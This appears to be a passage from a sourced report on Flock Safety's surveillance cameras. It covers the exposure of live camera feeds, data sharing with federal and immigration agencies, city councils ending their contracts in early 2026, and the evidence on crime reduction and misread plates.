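The video was detailed enough to follow individuals. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a camera zoomed in on a man rollerblading along a bike path and tracked him, and minutes later he appeared on another exposed camera farther along. When he stopped beneath one of the cameras, the reporters could see him watching rollerblading videos on his phone. Other cameras showed children on playground swings and Christmas shoppers loading their cars. Jordan said he had identified specific people from the footage with publicly available tools. He told WPTV (*Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in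 internet data breach*) that the recordings also revealed routines, such as a woman's 7 p.m. walks alone on a forest trail.

A 404 Media reporter drove to Bakersfield, California, to check the finding and walked in front of two of the cameras. He watched himself on his phone, without logging in, while colleagues hundreds of miles away watched the same feed. Jordan filmed himself in front of several cameras on the Brookhaven path. The reporters also matched a handful of other feeds to their locations and obtained Flock's Condor contracts with cities. Flock does not dispute that outsiders could see live and recorded video.

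The number of cameras is less certain. Jordan estimated he had found about 40 himself and said he stopped counting active ones at ten. Law Officer's *Flock Exposed* (2025), an article on a police trade site, gave a total of nearly 70 devices but did not describe all of them as Condors. Flock said only that the problem affected "a very small number".

### Flock's explanation

On December 23, Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025) attributed the exposure to a troubleshooting interface that had been "temporarily accessible on the internet". The company said it had fixed the problem and notified the affected customers, and that no plate readers were involved.

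Flock has given two accounts of how the interface became reachable. In an email to police departments that WPTV obtained, a Flock executive wrote that the cameras had been part of a standard test of compatibility with mobile carriers. The following March, Flock's security chief blamed a carrier, saying it had moved the cameras from a private network to the public one that cell phones use (Castaldo, 2026, *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*). Both accounts could be true if the carrier moved cameras that Flock was testing, but Flock did not connect them in either statement.

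The carrier's change exposed live video only because the interface had no login. Castaldo said Flock had intended the interface for technicians standing at the camera. Flock has since added a username and password, along with a system to detect similar network changes. *Trust Me, Bro*, van Pelt's reply on the site Have I Been Flocked?, objected that the private network had been the interface's only protection, so the carrier's own employees could have reached the video even before the mistake. That would depend on the carrier's internal controls.

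Castaldo also denied that anyone could use the interface to control a camera or to delete or alter recordings. Jordan said he could have deleted footage, and WPTV reported that outsiders could do so. In the 404 Media podcast interview *How Benn Jordan Discovered Flock's Cameras Were Left Streaming to the Internet*, the host said the reporters could have changed the cameras' logs but didn't. Because they left the logs alone, the dispute over deletion remains unsettled.

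Flock said the video was comparable to what anyone could see from a public road, and that "no sensitive or confidential information was accessed or accessible." The comparison is reasonable for a single glance at a street, but a passerby cannot replay the past month at a playground or follow someone's movements unseen from another state.

The company's broader claim that no attacker has ever accessed "customer data" depends partly on what that term covers. Flock's current contract language excludes raw footage, but the contract in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, includes it (van Pelt, 2026, *Has Flock Been Hacked?*). Van Pelt wrote that one of the exposed feeds came from Cedar Rapids and showed a man being loaded into an ambulance, footage that was customer data under that city's contract.

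It is also unclear how long the cameras were open. Castaldo called it "a short amount of time", while the podcast's host said "at least days, maybe weeks". Even one day would have been enough for a stranger to download a month of recordings.

It is also not known who else watched. Jordan found playback errors in a camera's log from 45 minutes before he first looked at it, when he had not yet told Gaines. He took this as a sign of an earlier viewer but acknowledged he could not prove it, and a Flock technician might have caused the errors. Someone else later emailed him that they had found a similar camera. Public services that catalog devices on the internet had already listed the cameras, so other people probably visited them.

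Residents have had trouble learning whether their city was affected. The Dallas Observer's *Surveillance Company Used by Local Police Agencies Exposed for Security Flaw* reports that Flock would not say whether any of the exposed cameras were in North Texas, though Dallas police said they did not use that type. On Florida's Treasure Coast, Vero Beach police told WPTV they were not involved, but every other municipality the station asked declined to say.

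In December, Langley told a Virginia police chief by email that Flock and the police were "under coordinated attack" by activists who wanted to defund the police. Jordan opposes much of what Flock does and calls himself a left libertarian. His politics don't affect whether the cameras were open, and the reporter in Bakersfield checked that for himself.

### Device flaws and open server logs

Gaines had been reporting flaws in Flock's other devices since early 2025. That May, Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025) disclosed four types of flaw, including passwords written into the software and a debugging connection left enabled. Flock rated the risk as low, saying that an attacker would need physical access to a device and even then could not get footage from it. It saw no need at the time to repair devices already in use, but it promised software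 updates.

Gaines published a longer paper on November 5, with more than 50 findings by van Pelt's count. The next day Flock Safety (2025) repeated that attackers would need physical access and "intimate knowledge" of the hardware. At least one flaw does not require physical access. *CVE-2025-59403 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a weakness in three Flock camera models that would let an attacker on the same local or wireless network run commands on the camera. The exposed Condors, by contrast, could be reached from anywhere in the world.

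Flock's "low" rating is also open to question. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the debugging flaw (*CVE-2025-47822*) at 6.4 out of 10, or medium.

Flock later withdrew part of its May 2025 assurance. It hired the security firm Bishop Fox to test its products between January and March 2026. *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026), published that September, reported that the testers had found 36 issues. Two were critical and seven were high severity, and Flock had fixed all nine. Castaldo also announced an update to stop thieves from extracting stored images from older plate readers, which Flock had earlier said nobody could do. Flock had dismissed the research partly because Gaines's test camera had never connected to its system or received updates. The new update suggests that at least this flaw also affected cameras in regular use. Flock maintains that nobody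 has ever used a camera to break into its cloud database.

In November 2025 a security researcher also found Flock server logs that anyone could read without logging in. Flock closed that gap in December.

### Two different failures

The exposed Condors were a separate problem from the immigration searches. Strangers could open the camera feeds without an account, so turning off National Lookup would not have protected them. Jordan worried mainly about stalkers and foreign governments watching the feeds, not immigration agents. Stronger logins would not have stopped the Dallas officer who typed "ICE+ERO", because he had a valid account and used the sharing system as Flock had built it. The two problems overlapped where weak login rules made it easier for federal agents to borrow a password, as in Palos Heights.

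Council records show that the security dispute reached local officials. The council's meeting packet in Whitewater, Wisconsin, included a fact sheet in which Flock responds to claims about hacked cameras and MFA but does not mention the Condor cameras. Critics also raised the 60 exposed feeds in written material for a council meeting. These documents show what council members were given, but not how they voted or why. When a wave of councils moved against Flock in January 2026, the Condor story was only weeks old and the immigration searches had been public for more than seven months, so the timing does not show how much the exposed feeds contributed to those decisions.

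## January 2026: city councils end or suspend contracts

By January 2026, local governments had been leaving Flock for seven months. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is challenging plate readers in court, lists 21 cancellations for 2025 in a database that excludes pauses and changes of vendor. Austin, Texas, let its contract expire in June after a backlash against its pilot program, and South Portland, Maine, also left that month. Oak Park and Evanston left in August and September, after the Illinois investigation into data sharing. Sedona, Arizona, canceled in September and banned plate readers altogether. Ten of the 21 cancellations came in December, including Eugene, Oregon; Flagstaff, Arizona; and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The database lists seven more for January.

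NPR counted at least 30 localities that canceled a contract or switched off their cameras between the start of 2025 and February 20, 2026, many of them in the last three months of that period, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). This is consistent with the law firm's count of 28 through January, which excludes pauses.

### What had changed by January

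In May 2025, most of what the public knew about searches run for ICE came from one log in Danville, Illinois. By the winter, reporters and campaigners were getting logs from their own police departments, and Flock had admitted running pilot programs with federal agencies. The immigration crackdown had also become more violent. In January, federal agents shot and killed two American citizens during an immigration operation in Minneapolis, starting with Renee Macklin Good on January 7. Mountain View Voice (2026) reported that hundreds of people joined protests in and around Mountain View, California, that month, and that residents feared raids before the Super Bowl in nearby Santa Clara on February 8.

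Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, California, told NPR that Good's death convinced her the city should not be in Flock's system at all. But her proposal to leave was public by the day after the shooting, so she and her two co-authors had probably written most of it beforehand. Bend, Oregon, decided to turn off its cameras on the day Good died, after weeks of local argument. The shooting may have hardened opinion in both cities, but their efforts to cancel had already begun.

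Gioino offered another explanation in Fortune, linking the cancellations to a Super Bowl ad for Ring, Amazon's home-camera company. The ad showed Ring cameras searching a neighborhood for a lost dog, and many viewers found it creepy. Ring and Flock had planned to connect their systems but dropped the plan. However, Flagstaff, Eugene, Hillsborough and Santa Cruz, which Gioino names, had decided before the ad aired. It may have helped campaigners later in February.

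### Santa Cruz: eight cameras and a 6-1 vote

The Santa Cruz council approved license-plate readers in 2023 over Mayor Fred Keeley's objection, and the city leased eight. The city's problems with them began in neighboring Capitola, where out-of-state and federal agencies had searched the police department's data more than three million times in 2024 and early 2025. Police and sheriffs' offices ran at least 190 of those searches for ICE, according to Santa Cruz Local (2025).

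On November 18, 2025, Santa Cruz's police chief, Bernie Escalante, told the council that his department had also shared data with police outside California, which state law forbids. He said that no city staff had meant to get around the law and that Flock had disabled the sharing on February 11. Flock Safety (2026) dates the change to March 2025. Escalante also took Santa Cruz out of statewide lookup, so that other California departments would need individual approval. Three weeks earlier, he had called case-by-case review too burdensome because outside agencies searched the city's data hundreds or thousands of times a day.

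The local campaign Get The Flock Out then obtained the city's search logs. It counted more than 3,700 searches between June 2024 and August 2025 for which California police gave reasons that included terms related to immigration agencies. Lookout Santa Cruz, a local news site, reported that "HSI" accounted for more than 2,700 of them and "ICE" for nearly 900. Santa Cruz Local did its own analysis through October 2025 and found nearly 4,000 such searches by 32 agencies.

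Nearly three-quarters of the searches in the campaign's total are HSI searches, and Escalante pointed out that these might have concerned crimes rather than immigration. The "ICE" entries were harder to dismiss, and they exposed a problem that Flock's February change had not addressed. Police inside California ran these searches, so if an officer gave the results to ICE, the violation would have happened in another department, where Santa Cruz could not see it.

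Few searches after July 2025 mentioned immigration. Santa Cruz Local noted that CalMatters had reported that month on illegal searches by ten California agencies. But Flock's keyword filter also took effect in California the same month, which could explain the drop. Many of the same agencies later ran hundreds of searches with no case number and no reason beyond "investigation".

The police wanted to keep the cameras. Escalante said they had helped his officers make 26 arrests between June 2024 and September 2025, and he considered the November restrictions adequate. He planned to make every department with access promise in writing not to run searches on behalf of immigration agents. In early December he was still waiting for Flock to send him contact details for those departments' administrators.

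City staff were drafting changes to the Flock contract when council members O'Hara, Shebreh Kalantari-Johnson and Renee Golder proposed ending it. In a report that Lookout Santa Cruz described before the vote, they wrote that the risk could not be "adequately mitigated under the current vendor relationship and federal administration". They said they were not criticizing the police or plate readers in general, and they accepted that some investigations would become harder.

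They backed the proposal for different reasons. O'Hara was disturbed by Flock's federal pilot and dissatisfied with Langley's explanation of it by phone. Kalantari-Johnson had voted for the Flock contract but said new information about the company had changed her mind. Golder, a steady supporter of the police, signed on reluctantly. She told Santa Cruz Local (2026) that fear and distrust of the national administration were so strong that canceling the contract could help some residents feel safe.

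About 50 people spoke at the council meeting on January 13. Lookout Santa Cruz reported that only one of them, Sergeant Joshua Trog, who represented the police officers' association, wanted to stay with Flock. He called residents' privacy concerns valid but said officers would lose an effective tool. Other speakers also raised the reports of hacked cameras.

Council member Sonja Brunner then moved to keep the cameras but share data only with local police and adjoining counties that promised not to run searches for the federal government, with independent auditors checking compliance. Nobody seconded her motion. The council voted 6-1 to end the contract, with Brunner opposed, and Santa Cruz became the first California city to do so. The contract required 30 days' notice, so it could end on February 12, about six weeks before it was due to expire.

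Brunner's plan would have prevented many of the flagged searches in the logs by shutting out distant agencies, including police in Newport Beach, Anaheim and Riverside County, hundreds of miles away, who had run some of them. But it still depended on the neighbors' promises and on Flock's settings. O'Hara wanted more assurance than that. She said the question was "whether we can guarantee" that nobody would use the data against the city's values.

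No vendor could easily give that guarantee, since an officer with access to the data can pass on what it shows. Peter Gelblum, who chairs the ACLU's local chapter, told the council that the only way to prevent misuse of the data was "to not collect it", according to Santa Cruz Local. The council instead told staff to look into another vendor with stronger local controls, although Keeley said he would probably vote against one.

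### Mountain View: a setting nobody admits to changing

Berkeley's police oversight board later described a setting that had been "silently enabled" in Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley. Mountain View's council approved a Flock pilot in May 2024. The police told residents that no agency outside California would have access to the data, and that each California agency would need the chief's approval and a signed agreement. About 75 agencies received access.

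The Mountain View Voice asked the city's police department for its search records in July 2025. Partly because of that request, police examined outside searches more closely and found two settings that violated department rules. National Lookup had been on for the city's first camera from the day the camera went live, August 14, 2024, until sometime that November. Statewide lookup had been on from the start until police turned it off on January 5, 2026. The roughly 600,000 searches by unapproved California agencies date from December 2024 through December 2025.

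The federal users were a mixed group. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) lists:

- ATF offices in Kentucky and in Nashville, Tennessee
- Langley Air Force Base in Virginia and an Air Force base in Ohio
- the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which manages federal property
- Lake Mead National Recreation Area in Nevada

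ICE was not among these agencies, and Joe Biden was still president. Flock's list of federal pilots includes ATF trials in Louisville and Nashville. If the ATF entries came from those trial accounts, trial users could search through National Lookup months before the Border Patrol could. Flock had no record of whether the searches returned any plates from Mountain View.

The city said Flock had turned on the national setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. A Flock spokeswoman replied that settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). But Flock could not tell the department who had switched the setting on or off, because it had not kept logs of such changes in 2024. When a television reporter later asked how the mistake had happened, the company's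 spokesperson did not answer directly.

On February 3, Flock conceded in an email to California police that data from some communities had gone out of state and that "clearer guidance and stronger safeguards" would have helped. It maintained that customers had always chosen whether to share their data. It also said that since June 2025, neither California agencies nor Flock itself could give police outside California access to the state's data.

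Brian Hofer, who runs the privacy group Secure Justice and had warned about Flock for years, doubted the city's version. He said in KQED's *As California Cities Grow Wary of Flock Safety Cameras* that the police had most likely turned on the settings themselves. He said police in Illinois and Colorado had opted in without understanding the consequences. According to the Mountain View Voice, the police department told the council in a report that a "single click" was enough to turn either lookup on or off, and that Flock's trainers had never mentioned the lookups.

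The Palo Alto Daily Post's *Palo Alto learns its license plate cameras could be searched* reported that agencies across the country could also search neighboring Palo Alto's 20 cameras for about two years. The city's police chief, James Reifschneider, said Flock had added a nationwide feature in late 2023 "unbeknownst to many users".

Hofer's explanation fits the start of the sharing well but the end less well, since someone turned the national setting off in November 2024, about four months before Flock disabled it across California. A police employee who did that would have had to know about a setting that the department says nobody there had heard of. KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts* reports that Mayor Emily Ann Ramos's city learned Flock had noticed the mistake and switched the setting off without telling the chief. Neither side can prove its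 case because there is no log.

Mountain View police were also partly responsible for how long the statewide access lasted. They had audited outside searches at "random intervals" and missed the unapproved agencies for 17 months. The police chief, Mike Canfield, said he could not explain why nobody had caught it sooner. The department had also approved access for police in El Cajon, which the state was suing for sharing data out of state. El Cajon police ran about 7,000 searches. Mountain View ended their access only on January 30, after the Voice asked about it.

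The released log does not show whether any of the 600,000 searches were for ICE, because the police blacked out the reasons. Canfield said that none had "jumped off the page" in an initial review. Get The Flock Out had flagged searches of Santa Cruz's cameras by Mountain View officers, among others, though the Mountain View searches may have been for HSI criminal cases.

On February 2, three days after the Voice published its findings, Canfield switched off all 30 cameras. In *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield* (2026), he wrote that he still valued the technology but no longer had confidence "in this particular vendor". He also wrote that he now knew the assurances he had given residents did not match how the system worked. He then recommended that the council end the contract.

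The council agreed unanimously on February 24, after dozens of people spoke against the cameras. Ramos described how frightened residents were of immigration enforcement. One speaker, George Duque, had fled Colombia with his family 35 years earlier. He said he could not imagine how he would have felt knowing he was being watched while ICE pursued families like his.

Council member Chris Clark asked whether police could keep searching Flock's database without contributing cameras. His colleagues were uncomfortable with using Flock's data after dropping the company. Alison Hicks also thought continued access could complicate the city's attempt to recover some of the $154,650 it had paid, according to the Mountain View Voice.

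### Staunton: an email from the chief executive

Staunton, a small city in western Virginia, had six Flock cameras, which its police chief, Jim Williams, had defended in public. On December 8, 2025, Williams received Langley's email about a "coordinated attack" by activists. Langley also accused them of wanting to "normalize lawlessness" and of using public records requests as a weapon.

Williams, a police officer for 41 years, replied four days later that he did not believe he was under attack. He wrote that local people were worried that the police could watch them and misuse the data, and that they were exercising their right to get answers from officials, which he called "democracy in action". On December 19 the city announced that it would cancel its Flock contract, explaining that Langley's narrative "does not reflect the city's values" (Graham, *Staunton to cancel Flock Safety camera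 contract*).

Staunton's officials objected to how Langley, Flock's chief executive, had described their residents. They did not say that the cameras had failed, and in its announcement the city credited police with "numerous successes" in using them. In the statements Graham quotes, neither Williams nor the city mentioned ICE or any search of Staunton's data. Graham's *Staunton Police Chief* reports that a month later Williams again attributed the decision to a disagreement in philosophy with Langley.

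The email probably had more effect because residents were already pressing the council to remove the cameras. One of them, Aaron Barmer, credited his neighbors' organizing for the cancellation. But Staunton canceled its contract only 11 days after Langley's email, and officials described no other new event.

Staunton is sometimes listed among the January cases because its contract formally ended on January 8, according to a resident's email quoted in Augusta Free Press' *Staunton police*. The decision to end it came in December, according to the Institute for Justice.

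### The January decisions

The table lists the seven January entries in the law firm's database, with details from local reports. A dash means the information is in neither the database nor the reports.

| Place | Date | Vote | Type of decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend, Oregon | January 7 | Council direction; no count | Nonrenewal, with cameras turned off early | Privacy and security |
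| Santa Cruz, California | January 13 | 6-1 | Early termination | Privacy, data sharing and distrust of Flock |
| Los Altos Hills, California | January 15 | Council vote; no count | Early termination | Privacy |
| Sunset Valley, Texas | January | 4-1 | Nonrenewal | — |
| Natick, Massachusetts | January | Town vote; no count | Nonrenewal after a pilot | — |
| Watertown, Massachusetts | January | — | Cancellation before installation | — |
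| Greenfield, Massachusetts | January | — | Early termination | No money left for the cameras |

The exact date for Los Altos Hills comes from a town notice that a reader quoted in a comment on the Voice's website. The database lists Natick as an early termination but describes a vote against renewal when the pilot expired.

Bend's city manager decided not to renew the city's Flock contract, which cost nearly $20,000 a year and ran until May. Council members agreed and told staff to turn off the four cameras immediately, a spokesperson told the local television station KTVZ. Residents had been criticizing the cameras on Reddit for weeks. They had also shared a YouTuber's December 22 video about how easy it was to collect Flock data, according to OPB's *Bend is the latest Oregon city to turn off Flock cameras* (2026). Of the January decisions, Bend's is the clearest sign that a council had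 heard fears about Flock's security as well as about police sharing data.

Santa Clara County, which includes Mountain View, put off its decision. In late January, Supervisor Betty Duong moved to delay renewal by a month while officials looked into data sharing.

### How much did immigration access matter?

Of the January cases, Santa Cruz best fits the claim that immigration agencies' access to the data caused the cancellations. Its logs contained hundreds of searches marked "ICE", and council members cited the danger to immigrants when they voted. In Mountain View, police also proved that outsiders had searched the city's data without permission, but the federal agencies they named were not immigration agencies. The mayor feared what could happen under the Trump administration. Immigration enforcement made the breach more alarming, even though nobody had shown that it was involved.

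Some cities left Flock because of what might happen to their data. Charlottesville, Virginia, had cut off other agencies' access to its ten cameras in June 2025, partly because of concern about ICE. City manager Sam Sanders still announced in December that the city would drop Flock, citing how other local, state and federal authorities might use the data, according to Charlottesville Tomorrow. Council member Michael Payne objected more broadly, telling WVTF (2026) that a private company should not be building "a national surveillance system" at all.

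Flagstaff had also tightened its rules. Its police withdrew from the national and statewide lookups, limited sharing to two local agencies and cut data retention from 30 days to 14. Residents still objected, citing the Texas abortion search, searches connected with protests and the federal government's use of data. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped stricter limits would let the city keep its 36 cameras, but she concluded that residents no longer trusted Flock. The council voted unanimously in December to cancel the contract.

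Santa Cruz, Mountain View and Flagstaff had all restricted outside access before they voted, so they could have kept the cameras under the new settings if access had been the only problem. They canceled because officials or residents doubted that the settings would hold. Canfield's loss of confidence and O'Hara's demand for a guarantee both concern the company more than any particular search.

Other local governments objected mainly to Flock's conduct or its contract. Cambridge canceled over what it called a "breach of trust". Hillsborough, North Carolina, objected in October to contract language that seemed to let Flock disclose data whenever it had a "good faith belief" that it needed to. Hillsborough's concern was also about access to data, but it came from reading the contract rather than from a search log.

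Other cities had reasons that had little to do with immigration. Greenfield ran out of money. In Mountlake Terrace, Washington, the council voted unanimously in December to cancel its contract because of division in the community and concerns about public records, according to The Herald's *Mountlake Terrace cancels Flock Safety contract* (2025).

None of the Institute for Justice's 28 summaries through January mentions ICE or immigration. This is weak evidence against the immigration explanation, because each summary is only a line long and even the one for Santa Cruz leaves immigration out. Capitola is a better test. Its logs contained at least 190 searches on behalf of ICE, stronger evidence than Mountain View had, but the city still had its ten cameras in February, according to City on a Hill Press (2026). Several other cities left Flock without any proof of immigration searches.

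### The case for staying

San Francisco kept its Flock cameras, and Oakland renewed and expanded its contract in December 2025 despite privacy concerns. A Flock spokesperson told Gioino that the company could adapt its system to any community's laws and values, and that cities were "doing themselves a disservice" by leaving without addressing the underlying concerns. This criticism is fair for cities that planned to buy similar cameras elsewhere, but less persuasive for Mountain View, which had asked for a system adapted to its rules and believed it had one.

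Brunner argued in Santa Cruz that the city could keep a useful police tool and fix the sharing. Jon Primuth, a council member in South Pasadena, California, raised two other concerns when his city dropped Flock after January. He doubted that the people speaking against the cameras represented most residents, and he worried that another vendor's cameras would be less useful because so many neighboring cities used Flock, LAist reported. His first concern is hard to dismiss, since the people who come to a council meeting are not a random sample. In Santa Cruz, about 50 speakers supplied most of the public testimony. His second concern is an argument for the shared network, the feature that worried opponents most.

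Paris Lewbel of Flock told KTVU that cities were leaving because of misinformation and that the company does not share data with ICE or CBP. Lewbel warned that crimes would take longer to solve and that some victims might never get justice. But Santa Cruz and Mountain View had based their decisions on their own search logs and on what Flock had told them, and CBP had searched Flock's cameras directly until August 2025.

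Chuck Page, the mayor of Saratoga, had a stronger case. The Santa Clara County sheriff polices his small city, which is near Mountain View, and used 72 Flock cameras there. The city had paid for seven and residents for the other 65. Page said he understood why people did not want to share data with ICE, but the sheriff never let any other agency search the cameras. Mountain View had also had a strict policy on paper, but Page said the sheriff's office checked its Flock data every two weeks. He had no vote on the county's contract, which the supervisors ended the same day Mountain View canceled its own.

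## The evidence on crime and errors that councils weighed

The police chiefs in Santa Cruz and Mountain View still valued plate readers when their councils dropped Flock. Police say the cameras help them find stolen cars, missing people and suspects, and this has persuaded some councils. Carrollton, Texas, renewed its contract for 82 cameras over residents' objections, as Rivas Valenzuela (2026) reported in *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract*.

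The San Diego Police Department, which uses Flock cameras at up to 500 streetlight locations, made one of the most detailed cases for them in its *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025). In March 2024, police added the license plate of a missing man with dementia to their hot list. A camera photographed his car, and officers found him driving nearby, disoriented but safe. A week later, cameras detected a stolen Lexus entering a shopping mall, where police arrested five people. The car had been taken four days earlier in a carjacking and kidnapping.

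The department said that over the year the cameras helped it arrest 208 suspects, 175 of them for vehicle theft, and recover 223 stolen vehicles. It said they also helped with about a third of the city's 35 homicide investigations, including four that would otherwise have gone unsolved.

Police in Eugene, Oregon, said the cameras helped them recover stolen cars sooner. Right Now Oregon's *Eugene Police Say License Plate Readers Cut Stolen Car Recovery Times* (2025) reported that recoveries were 30% faster with the cameras, taking an average of 15.3 hours compared with nearly 50 in 2024. Those figures conflict, because a drop from 50 hours to 15.3 would be about 69%. The 15.3 hours was more likely the time saved, which is about 30% of 50. Eugene still canceled its contract the following month.

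### What arrest counts leave out

A count of arrests made "with Flock" includes every case in which a camera helped, even if police would have solved it without one. A statewide alert had also gone out for San Diego's missing man, so a patrol officer might have found him later that night. Some of the 223 stolen cars would also have been recovered without the cameras, since owners find many stolen cars themselves and others turn up abandoned. To measure what the cameras added, a researcher has to estimate how many cases police would have solved without them.

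The San Diego police acknowledged that they could not compare investigation times before and after the cameras arrived, because they had not recorded the earlier times. They reported that vehicle thefts fell by more than 20% in the year of installation and called the trend encouraging. But in Denver, vehicle thefts fell 29% between April 2025, when the city's Flock cameras were on, and April 2026, when they were off, according to Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026). Car theft was falling across the country, so neither city's figures show whether the cameras affected thefts.

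### Studies with a comparison group

The best estimate comes from a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists and former police officers, who summarized it in City Journal. They identified the month when each of 216 police agencies switched on its first fixed plate reader, then used FBI data to compare the change in crime there with the change in places without the cameras. Because the agencies started at different times, a single national event is unlikely to explain the result. City Journal puts the comparison group at about 1,800 agencies of similar size, while Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* puts it at 3,108 jurisdictions.

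Vehicle theft fell about 11% in the first year relative to the comparison group, with no similar drop in other property crime. The share of vehicle thefts that police solved by arrest, known as the clearance rate, rose about 16%. That gain is small in absolute terms. A 16% rise from the 2023 national rate of 8.2% would bring it to about 9.5%, or 13 more solved cases per 1,000 thefts. Police did not recover a larger share of stolen cars, but they typically recovered them about six hours sooner.

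Clearances began rising before the cameras' recorded start date. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy plate readers as part of a wider push against car theft, so the cameras cannot account for all the arrests. That wider push could also explain the fall in thefts. They treat the lack of a similar fall in other property crime as evidence that the cameras reduced thefts, but a campaign aimed at car thieves could also reduce car theft without affecting burglary. They describe an early change only for clearances, which is a reason to trust the theft result more. Still, the 11% fall in thefts is better read as the combined effect of the cameras and any other measures introduced with them.

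Flock supplied the installation dates but did not fund the research or shape its results, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). The company also says the fall was largest in places that started with the most car theft. The paper did not examine violent crime.

Studies of single cities are harder to interpret. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) covers Atlantic City, New Jersey, a barrier-island city that put readers on every road in and out. Shootings, vehicle thefts and property crime fell after the expansion, but overall violent crime did not. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, points out that the city launched another anti-crime program the same month and that the study had no comparison city.

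*The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examined a network of fixed cameras in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police there solved more vehicle thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras. But Reason Foundation reports that the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers accounted for differences between cases. Two older randomized trials of readers on patrol cars found no fall in car theft, but those readers cover a road only while an officer is there.

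The evidence gives a council some reason to expect fewer car thefts, but much less reason to expect police to solve many more crimes of other kinds.

### Flock's own numbers

Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve Anyway* makes a much larger claim, that the company's products help solve 700,000 crimes a year, or 10% of all reported crime in the United States. Between April and June 2023, the company asked its police customers how many arrests they could directly attribute to a Flock camera, then combined their answers with FBI data. Hanania notes in *Flock, Mass Surveillance, and the Collapse* that only 123 departments gave usable answers, but he still thinks the cameras probably explain the recent fall in crime.

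The survey has the same weakness as San Diego's count because officers had to judge which arrests they owed to the cameras. Flock then projected the answers of 123 customers onto the whole country. The 10% figure is also hard to reconcile with data on car theft, the crime that plate readers suit best. Police cleared only 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, using all methods combined. For Flock's average to be correct, its cameras would have to solve a larger share of other crimes, or "solved" would have to include cases without an arrest.

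Flock employees did the study, with two academics overseeing it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he "would have done things much differently", according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He had changed his own research plans because he found police records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics.

Flock also says that in a 2026 survey of nearly 700 agencies, more than 40% reported that its technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Mourtgos and Adams found no rise in the share of stolen cars recovered. Both findings can be true if the cameras often help find cars that police or their owners would have found anyway.

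Flock's claims about individual cities have similar problems. It credited its cameras with an 80% fall in residential burglaries in San Marino, California, in early 2021 compared with the same period of 2020. Cyrus Farivar disputed this in Forbes in 2024, reporting that burglaries had risen slightly and that serious crime had barely changed. Even if the 80% figure was correct for those months, a small city has so few burglaries that a handful can produce a large percentage change. The pandemic also kept many people at home in early 2021, leaving burglars fewer empty houses.

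Flock Safety (2025) reported that Oakland's clearance rate for violent crime improved by 11% after the city installed the company's cameras. But the city installed them jointly with the California Highway Patrol, whose involvement might account for some of the gain. The cameras also produced more alerts than Oakland's officers could handle. According to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, they generated over 1.09 million in 2025, about 3,000 a day, and police left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off.

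### Misread plates and outdated hot lists

The police department in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen cars or cars linked to felonies and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71%. None of the misreads led to a stop, because a dispatcher first compares the photograph with the wanted plate and an officer then checks the plate on the car itself. The department stressed that the 71% applies only to alerts, not to searches that officers run themselves.

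This does not necessarily contradict Flock's claim to convert over 96% of plates correctly. Wanted cars are rare, so even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than real ones. Suppose cameras read a million plates and get 4% of them wrong. If one misreading in 1,000 happens to match a wanted plate, the result is

1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.001 = 40 false alerts.

If cameras produce 40 false alerts by misreading plates and also correctly identify 16 wanted cars, 40 of the 56 alerts, or 71%, will be false. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a council needs to know what share of alerts are false as well as how often the cameras misread plates.

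Flock attributed Roseville's errors to a "particularly unique deployment", with older hardware and cameras mounted higher and farther from the cars than it recommends. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*, which cites Business Insider for the company's explanation, notes that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment and could have replaced it. Roseville had also asked for cameras that capture only the backs of cars, but San Diego's cameras read rear plates too. One resident's plate set off repeated false alerts because the cameras kept reading an 8 as a 9, so the 1,011 errors involved fewer than 1,011 cars. Roseville's cameras also missed cars that police were looking for, according to Jalopnik.

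Elsewhere, officers have acted on misread plates. In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a Flock camera misread one character of an SUV's plate. Police ordered a couple out at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back, and realized the mistake several minutes later. The Institute for Justice, a law firm, includes the case in *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), a list of incidents since 2018 that had grown to 37 entries by that fall. One entry is Roseville's alert rate rather than a stop. Officers pointed guns at people in nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases the firm first analyzed.

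Machine errors caused only about a third of those 27 cases. In the rest, people had entered the wrong information or misunderstood what the system showed. After an attempted carjacking, San Diego police used Flock to search for a red Alfa Romeo by its appearance and found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. They arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

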